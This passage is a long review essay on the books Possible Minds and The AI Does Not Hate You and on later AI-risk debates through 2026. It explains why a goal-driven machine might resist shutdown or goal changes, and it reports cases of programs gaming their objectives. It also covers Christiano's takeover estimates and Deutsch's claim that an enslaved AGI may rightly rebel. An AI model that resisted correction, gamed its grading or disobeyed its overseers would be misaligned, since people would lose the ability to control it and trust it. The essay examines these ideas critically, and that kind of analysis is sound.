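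Pinker was particularly suspicious of arguments that multiply a tiny probability by the enormous value of humanity's future. By that reasoning, he said, people should prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether that was a good idea. Pinker is right about this form of argument, but few people who worry about AI need it, since the median estimate in the survey that Tallinn cited was 5%, which is not tiny.

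### Narrow AI, then and now

Pinker's remaining argument was that the AI of the day was nowhere near general intelligence. He wrote that it succeeded only where the inputs and outputs were well defined, the training data were vast, the measure of success was immediate and precise, the environment did not change, and "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". This fairly described most systems in 2019, although AlphaZero already looked many moves ahead.

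The part about reasoning is now plainly out of date, because models can complete programming jobs too long to do without dividing them into steps. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon on its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

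Mathematics provides a clearer case of abstract reasoning. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can work out the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs establish that working out the permanent, by any method, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that month in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

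Some parts of Pinker's description have held up better. Proofs can be checked, as could the answers to METR's 27-hour tasks, so these successes come from areas where success can be measured precisely. However, METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. The proofs don't test his claim that knowledge of the physical world can be gained only as fast as events there unfold, since mathematicians need no laboratory. But Kahneman was right to warn, for the Edge conference of 2018, against declaring what AI "cannot do", since Pinker's statement appeared five months later and held for less than eight years.

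### Deutsch on AGIs as people

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, has no doubt that AGI is possible. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that an AGI would be a person, and that most plans for controlling it are therefore wrong and self-defeating.

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Nobody can say in advance which guesses a problem will require, so a thinker must be free to consider any idea, including ideas about what to aim for. Ordinary AI works the opposite way. Chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's design of 1948 by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. An AGI could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or refuse to play. Old introductions to computing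 called the computer a Totally Obedient Moron, or TOM, whereas Deutsch wants a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

Deutsch's evidence that obedience destroys creativity comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, people who could think invented almost nothing, and he believes their societies used reward and punishment to train children out of wanting anything new. This is speculative, because he infers the oppression mostly from the lack of progress. He mentions the effect of small populations only in a footnote, where he plays it down with the example of ancient Athens.

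Deutsch concludes that making an AGI would be like raising a child. It should have full human rights and membership of an open society, and if its makers enslaved it, it would be morally entitled to rebel. By this standard, Russell's machine, whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, would be either a slave or not an AGI. Deutsch also doesn't worry about an AI obsessed with making paperclips, because he thinks a mind forced into one obsession loses the creativity it would need to overcome unexpected obstacles.

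He also does not accept that AGIs might think thoughts people could never understand. He argues that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory, and that technology can give humans more of both. That may be true in the long run, but it would be little help to people in a dispute with a machine that already thinks a thousand times faster than they do.

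Pinker challenged the central claim in their conversation on Walker's podcast. Deutsch said there that if a system is to be creative, "then it can't be obedient", and that the most likely AGI disaster would be a slave revolt. He gave the example of someone in 1900 looking for a way to produce unlimited electricity. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have found nuclear power. Pinker agreed that such a machine should have no limits on its knowledge but asked why it should have none on its goals. He said it could look for new medicines without wanting to get up and walk around. Deutsch replied that a creative system constantly has to choose between conflicting paths, and to do that it needs values it can change.

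Pinker makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Deutsch's example shows that intermediate aims must be flexible, but an engineer can abandon steam for uranium without changing the final aim of cheap electricity. In any case, Pinker would rather build tools than agents.

Deutsch has since restated his position in a reply to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had asked whether a future GPT-8 would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said it would, because thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". The proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not meet that standard, since people had posed the problem decades earlier, but they make it harder to believe that original work requires a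 disobedient mind.

### Other dangers

Pinker thinks the danger is largely imaginary, and Deutsch thinks it would come from treating AGIs badly. Several other contributors are as worried as Russell, but about something else.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the immediate risk was that people would mistake limited systems for minds. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, a version of his essay that Wired published on the day the book came out, Dennett (2019) insists that "we're making tools, not colleagues". He regards humanlike touches in software as false advertising, and wants the law to hold companies responsible if they encourage more trust than a system deserves. He thinks people who use AI for life-or-death decisions should need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do. He suggests a reversed Turing test that tests the human judge, who gets no licence until they can find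 the system's weaknesses.

Dennett accepts that conscious machines are possible in principle but sees no reason to make them. He once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He argues that such a robot has nothing to lose, since locking it up would hardly trouble it and dismantling it would not kill it if a copy of its software survived. Deutsch answers in his own essay that a copy needs hardware to run on and that a court could fine an AGI, leaving it with fewer resources. Dennett's proposals on trust have aged better than his hope that engineers would stop at tools, since companies now sell AI agents that act on their users' behalf.

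Rodney Brooks, whose comparison of AI progress with warp drives made him one of the firmest sceptics of 2015, considers the present situation "much more pernicious" than Wiener's worst fears, according to Brockman's summary. He objects to companies taking people's personal data under cover of terms of use that few understand, and he asks for the kind of moral leadership Wiener showed when he refused money from corporations and the military.

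Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to deep learning because it is opaque. It usually gives the right result, but when it doesn't, nobody can tell what went wrong or what to fix. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning*, also argues that systems which learn only statistical patterns cannot reason about interventions. For instance, weather records show that a falling barometer comes before a storm, but they don't show that pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one. The limit applies to systems that only observe, since a system that can run experiments, or learn from people's descriptions of experiments, has other sources of causal knowledge.

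Opacity is also the subject of the "third law" proposed by George Dyson, a historian of technology. It holds that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Dyson sees a loophole, as Long Now quotes him, because people can build a thing without understanding it, so superhuman AI need not wait until they understand intelligence. Deep learning shows he is right about this. He also calls provably good AI a myth, which would rule out the kind of guarantee Russell is looking for. But the law is an aphorism, and Dyson gives no reason why engineers could not prove one important fact about a system they do not understand as a whole.

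Alison Gopnik's essay is the least alarmed of these. In a version of it in Smithsonian Magazine, *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, she describes AI as mostly a set of techniques for finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data, whereas small children already know about plants, machines and other people's beliefs. She thinks programmers could get useful hints from how children learn. She has since called AI a "cultural technology", and Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* includes a discussion of whether AI is really intelligent or more like a very sophisticated library.

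### The reviews

The trade press liked the book. Publishers Weekly found it "enlightening, entertaining, and exciting", and thought the authors at least agreed on the main question, which was what dangers AI might present. Kirkus said readers would not find a better introduction. In *Ready for Robots?* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Kenneth Cukier praised the essays' respect for the human mind and their humility about its limits.

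Dennett mentions that Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used thousands of times more energy than a human brain. Rich Lord's review in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette gave the figures as 85,000 watts for Watson and 20 for the brain. Indrė Žliobaitė, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, made energy the theme of a review for Nature Machine Intelligence, *AI minds need to think about energy constraints* (2019).

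The harshest review was *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* (Selinger, 2019), in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, says he has found more thoughtful work on AI elsewhere. He mainly objects that the book has too little about corporate power. He notes that Tallinn distrusts corporations but proposes nothing realistic to limit them. He also regrets that Brockman gave the last chapter to the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who expects that people will mostly do what AIs suggest.

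Selinger calls Pinker "Pollyannaish" about surveillance. Pinker had written that he isn't worried about it, because freedom of thought depends on norms and laws and hardly at all on technology. Persecutors burned heretics in the age of quill pens, he points out, and the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. Selinger replies that cameras are changing from devices that store footage into systems that analyse it as it arrives and alert the authorities. Pinker's examples show that repression doesn't require advanced technology, but a repressive government could still benefit from having it.

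Kelsey Piper reviewed the book for Vox together with Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, and was "intrigued, fascinated, and alarmed in turn". She was struck that experts put general AI anywhere from 20 years to two centuries away and disagreed even about basic definitions. In a passage that Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes, she wrote that at best they were like blind men feeling different parts of an elephant, and at worst they were walking into "a deadly mistake" because they did not treat their colleagues' very different expectations as a warning sign. She also found them very worried about another "AI winter", a collapse in progress and funding. Mind Matters, whose publisher promotes belief in human exceptionalism, added a warning from the software engineer Brendan Dixon that AI was nearing the limits of what more data and computing power could achieve. Over the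 next seven years, however, AI continued to advance with more data and computing power.

Piper's criticism is fair for the book as a whole. Contributors rarely take up one another's arguments in detail, though Deutsch does so in answering Dennett about punishment. Pinker mentions "contributors to this volume" who share Wiener's fears without naming them, and he and Russell did not discuss their differences point by point until the podcast sixteen months later.

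## June 2019: The AI Does Not Hate You and its reception

Tom Chivers had more room than the essayists in *Possible Minds*, who had a few pages each. He used his book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, to find out whether he should believe the people who think AI might kill his children. One of them, Paul Crowley, a Google engineer, had told him, "I don't expect your children to die of old age." Crowley meant that AI would either destroy them or make them immortal.

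The title comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the rationalists' best-known writer, who wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Aaronson, in *Book Review* (October 2019), compares this with the fate of the woolly mammoth, which people wiped out while pursuing other things.

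### How Chivers got to know the rationalists

Chivers trained in philosophy and spent ten years at the Telegraph and BuzzFeed. In 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and some rationalists, pleased that a journalist had understood it, wrote to him. Two years later he interviewed Yudkowsky for an article about AlphaGo, and a literary agent suggested a book. In an early description of *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the literary agency Janklow & Nesbit promised a look at "a very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture", but the finished book is much friendlier.

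Chivers interviewed rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere, and read a lot of what they had written online. Many were wary of the press. Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, by Skype, and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex, kept his distance. Crowley was more welcoming and helped Chivers get to know the community. Chivers has said that he never had full access and remained on the fringe. He was therefore better placed to judge the rationalists' arguments, which anyone could read, than how they treated one another.

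### From mailing lists to LessWrong

The story begins in the 1990s with transhumanists who hoped to live for ever or copy their minds onto computers, and debated the future on email lists. Yudkowsky joined them as a teenager. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson wrote to the same group. At first Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, but in the early 2000s he came to believe that one with the wrong goals would kill everyone. He started his own list, SL4, where members argued about how to prevent this.

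Yudkowsky decided that people could not follow the argument about AI because they reasoned badly in general. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of posts about how to think, first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Hanson, and then on LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The community grew up around these posts. Asterisk's *rat traps* later described the community's writing as "frequently insightful, sometimes obvious, often annoying and rather pompous".

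Chivers also describes the "semi-death" of LessWrong, when Yudkowsky had said most of what he wanted to say and other writers moved to their own blogs. Hanson suggested to him that the founders were the kind of people who insist on rebuilding everything from scratch. That description does not fit LessWrong very well, since the site mostly copied existing ones such as Reddit. Chivers missed LessWrong's revival, which a new team had announced in June 2017.

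### The paperclips and the broom

When Chivers told people what he was writing about, they usually mentioned the *Terminator* films. In the Irish Times article *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, he recommends Disney's *Fantasia* instead. Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom does exactly what he told it and floods the place.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a more famous example of the same fault. It never stops making paperclips, because each new one raises its score. The broom is more instructive because it has the fault even though its goal is modest and can be finished, which is an obvious remedy to try.

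Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and is 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket would make it 99.9% sure and raise the expected score to 0.999. The gain is only 0.009, but stopping gains nothing and the flood doesn't lower the score, so the broom keeps pouring. The next bucket might make it 99.99% sure, a gain of 0.0009, and the broom has a reason to continue as long as it isn't completely certain that the cauldron is full.

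The broom's designers could subtract 0.001 from its score for every bucket that ends up on the floor. The first extra bucket would still add 0.009 − 0.001 = 0.008, but the second would lower the score by 0.0001, so the broom would stop. This works for spilled water. But the broom might also bar the door so that nobody could tip the cauldron over, and the designers have set no penalty for that. Pinker thinks only very foolish engineers would leave out something important, whereas Chivers thinks this is an easy mistake to make.

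Mickey would also find it hard to change the broom's goal. In *AI*, an extract from the book, Chivers (2019) explains that a machine has reason to stop people from changing its goal as well as from switching it off, because a broom that no longer had the goal of filling the cauldron would be less likely to fill it. He illustrates this with Odysseus, who scores 10 for getting home, 0 for hitting the rocks and an extra 1 for hearing the Sirens. If he blocks his ears, he can expect 10. If he listens with his hands free, he steers onto the rocks and gets 1 at most. If he has his crew tie him to the mast, he gets 11, because the ropes stop his later self from acting on different wishes.

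Peter McCluskey, a rationalist who knows many of the people in the book, has doubts about the example of Odysseus and the Sirens. McCluskey (2019), in *Book review*, asks how anyone could tell whether the Sirens change what Odysseus wants or only deceive him about what will happen. The difference matters because people find it hard to say which of their own wishes are final goals and which are only means to something else. It is less obvious what an AI with mixed, humanlike goals would protect than what a chess program would, since the chess program has one clear goal.

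Chivers's interviewees also disagreed about whether fixed goals are bad. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, told Chivers that making the goal stable was the first step towards safety. Chivers adds that a machine built to cure cancer would be little use if it suddenly took up ornithology. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funds AI safety research, asked Chivers to imagine a world-dominating AI that had fixed the values of 1800 for ever. A safe machine would have to keep its purpose when it had good reason to but, unlike the broom, also give it up when people had learned better.

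Chivers also gives real examples alongside the cartoon. In 2018 researchers described a program that had evolved to win at noughts and crosses against other programs. It made moves billions of squares away from the board, and its opponents crashed trying to represent a board that large. Another program, meant to sort lists, deleted them and returned empty lists, which counted as sorted. Chivers imagines a stronger system that is asked to cure cancer and finds it quicker to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The real programs show that machines can satisfy an instruction in ways nobody intended, but they had no plans and no understanding of people, so the nuclear scenario needs a separate argument.

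Chivers also relies on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which might take only hours or days and leave no time to correct mistakes. *More Was Possible*, a 2025 Asterisk essay by a writer who shares the worry about superintelligence, calls such an explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who take the danger seriously. On a related point, McCluskey says the book gives only "vague hints" about why other AIs could not stop a bad one.

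### How likely is it?

The rationalists try to attach probabilities to their beliefs and to revise them by Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far new evidence should change a probability. A smoke alarm will do as an invented example. Suppose a house has a fire on one night in a thousand, and the alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and on 2% of nights without one. Then

P(fire | alarm) = P(alarm | fire) × P(fire) / P(alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4.5%

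A fire is about 45 times more likely once the alarm has gone off. There is probably still no fire, but it is worth getting out of bed.

Chivers takes the same attitude to AI. In his Irish Times article he reports that AI researchers put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 15–20% on average. Even if their estimate is ten times too high, he says, the chance is still 1 or 2% in his children's lifetime. He puts his children's chance of dying in a road accident at about 0.5%, and he worries about that a lot.

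The comparison depends on which survey he uses. The median answer in the survey that Tallinn cited was 5%, and a tenth of that is 0.5%, no more than the risk on the roads. Both figures are also opinions about something that has never happened, so they are much weaker evidence than accident statistics. Such figures are also easy to misread. Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019), a leading article about the book, says that about a fifth of researchers believe AGI would result in human extinction, but researchers who all put the chance at 20% would not expect it to happen.

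Chivers found the arguments for AI risk hard to fault but could not quite believe the conclusion. Late in the book he describes trying "internal double crux", an exercise that helps people work through two conflicting attitudes of their own. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches courses in reasoning. He told the head of CFAR, "I'm scared for my children."

In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Chivers thinks AI is not certain to destroy humanity but is likely enough to do so that people can't ignore the possibility. He sees "a small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day look back and think that Yudkowsky and Bostrom, with SL4 and LessWrong, saved the world. For that to happen, the danger must be real, somebody must avert it, and the rationalists must have made the difference, so a reader could rate the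 danger much higher than Chivers does and still think this outcome unlikely.

The rationalists might also have made matters worse. James Ball notes in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) that Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. A full account of Yudkowsky's influence should include the laboratories he helped to inspire as well as his warnings.

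### Cults, a basilisk and the culture wars

In a part of the book called "Dark Sides", Chivers asks whether the rationalists are a cult. They had a revered founder, a coming apocalypse and, in many cases, several romantic partners at once. He concludes that they are not a cult. One good reason to agree is that they enjoyed being challenged. Aaronson remarks that Chivers kept raising objections that, if correct, would have destroyed their worldview, and that the rationalists relished them.

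The next chapter is titled "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth". People may believe in an AI apocalypse because they are afraid of dying, but AI may still be dangerous. Critics still argue from motive. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a hostile New Statesman profile, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing an obsession with death and the fear of a "techno-deity". Even if this is true of Yudkowsky, it does not refute the argument about the broom.

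Roko's basilisk is the strangest episode. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. It would make a perfect copy of each person's mind and torture the copy, which on this view would amount to torturing the person. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made it famous. The threat is weak, because once the AI exists, torturing people cannot make it exist sooner. One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who gave in. In its summary of the book, the publisher promises an explanation of why readers probably need not worry. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes the programmer Carl Brown, who took Chivers's description as evidence of an "unhinged" belief. That is a fair word for the idea,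 but the case for AI risk does not depend on the basilisk.

Chivers gives about six pages each to feminism and to the neoreactionaries, who reject democracy. The feminism chapter is largely about Aaronson. In a 2014 comment on his own blog, he wrote that as a young man he had become suicidal from fear of seeming like a sexual predator, and that he did not recognise himself in feminist accounts of male privilege. Some feminist bloggers ridiculed him. Alexander defended him in a 10,000-word reply, arguing that privilege has more than one dimension, so a society can make life miserable for both women in science and shy men. Chivers found Aaronson's comment "thoughtful and rather sweet".

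Chivers argues that neoreactionaries came to the rationalists and stayed because the rationalists debated them politely, while other websites banned people with extreme views. This is plausible, and it would be hard to prevent without giving up the habit of hearing people out. But the explanation treats the far right as outsiders who joined the community, which later critics do not accept.

### The reviews

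People in or near the community loved the book. Aaronson called it "a triumph". He thought it was nearly the only study of the rationalists by an outsider that judged their ideas as true or false, rather than as quirky or offensive. He expected critics to complain that Chivers was so sympathetic that he must be a rationalist himself, and answered that Chivers treats the rationalists as clever people he might learn from but still challenges them constantly. This is a reasonable defence, but it comes from someone Chivers defends in the book and counts as a member of the community.

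McCluskey, who had been mostly an insider since 2012, often reacted to a passage with "that's close, but not quite right", and usually blamed the rationalists for explaining themselves badly. He had some substantial complaints. Chivers calls the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians", but most of the leading ones avoid committing to such a specific moral theory. Chivers also ends seven chapters on biases by warning that knowing about biases can make people more biased, but does not connect this warning with CFAR's exercises, which are meant to help.

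McCluskey also criticised Karnofsky's proposal, which Chivers reports, for treaties requiring laboratories to submit any AGI design to outside scrutiny before switching it on. He thought such a treaty would suit a project like the first atomic bomb, which involved very few tests. For AGI, he expected hundreds of serious attempts, and perhaps millions of occasions on which a developer turned on a new version. Inspectors could not examine them all, so a treaty would have to name the few design choices that matter, and he saw no sign that experts agreed on those.

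David Wood, a futurist who already worried about AI risk, found the book friendly and fair-minded. In *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (Wood, 2019), he estimated that he already knew half of the book well and that about a fifth was pretty new to him. The book had not changed his mind about anything, but he recommended it to people who were unsure what to think.

Reviewers outside the community were more varied. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs Marginal Revolution, quoted the verdict in April 2019 without adding his own opinion. Poole (2019), in a Spectator review titled *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, called the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". Poole accepted that people should take even an unlikely extinction seriously, as they do with asteroids, but preferred Russell's *Human Compatible* as better reasoned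 and more orderly. In India's Business Standard, Balakrishnan wrote in *Saving the world from AI?* that the book had shown him how many well-funded institutions there were. The publisher, Hachette, quotes The Times, which called the book "an intellectual history of our times" and chose it as one of its books of the year. Hachette also quotes the TLS, whose reviewer thought Chivers wrote movingly about his fears but followed a formula from 1990s magazine writing on Silicon Valley.

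The paperback has a different title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, and a new subtitle that calls the rationalists "geeks". Chivers's agents list it and the original as separate books, but the bookseller Schweitzer correctly lists it as another edition.

### From 2019 to 2026

Chivers did not become a campaigner. In a 2020 interview he still called the danger plausible, but said he gave his own money to charities that fight malaria and parasitic worms, because there he could be sure it made a difference. He wondered whether AI risk was a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a thief promises such an enormous reward tomorrow that handing over your wallet seems a good bet however unlikely he is to pay. His own estimate of 1 or 2% is much too high for that comparison. He also said that when he disagreed with Crowley or Anna Salamon of CFAR, his first thought was that he was probably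 wrong, which gives some support to those who find him too sympathetic.

In the week of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, Chivers discussed the subject with the writer Ian Leslie. In *FLASHPOINTS #10*, Leslie (2023) gave their conversation a subtitle that mentioned worrying less about climate change and more about "killer algorithms". Chivers later wrote a book about Bayes' theorem, *Everything Is Predictable*.

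Events that came to light after Chivers finished the book have cast more doubt on his portrait of the community than on his account of its ideas. Ball notes that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired both Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business, and an activist known as Ziz, whose extremist offshoot of the rationalists is accused of leading to several killings and suicides. A violent offshoot does not make the whole community a cult, but it suggests that Chivers should have discussed that question at greater length.

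Ian Duncan, a software engineer, goes further in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He argues that the community itself "incubated" abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and that this matters now that its former members want the public to trust them about AI. Chivers had described extremists who arrived from outside and found a polite audience. If Duncan is right, Chivers was too generous, perhaps partly because he relied on willing interviewees. The history is much more relevant to whether such people should hold power over AI than to whether their warnings are true.

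Aaronson changed more than Chivers did. In his 2019 review he did not know whether a misaligned AI was worth worrying about in his lifetime "or even 500 years". He had grown closer to the rationalists partly because they stood by him in 2014, and one of his readers objected that this was a good reason to join a social club but a poor one to join an intellectual movement. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, where he designed a way to choose a language model's words so that someone with a secret key could later tell a machine had written them.

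Aaronson has not become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, who puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, according to Arc. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In a review with the same title, Aaronson admired the book's use of recent events but was "not nearly as confident" of the outcome, and he doubted whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He invited Soares to speak at his university the following February.

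Aaronson's 2019 review also mentions a former student, Paul Christiano, who had "defected" from quantum computing to research on AI risk. Christiano later helped invent the standard method of training language models from human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called his most important sentence, which was that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military.

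Christiano's reason for concern resembles the broom example. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he fears training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

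In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a takeover requires a system that powerful, the two figures imply that such a system would take over in roughly three cases out of ten. These are one expert's judgements and nobody can check them against past cases, but 10% in a single year is at least five times what Chivers allowed for his children's whole lives.

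Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes AI systems will work out a better one in time.
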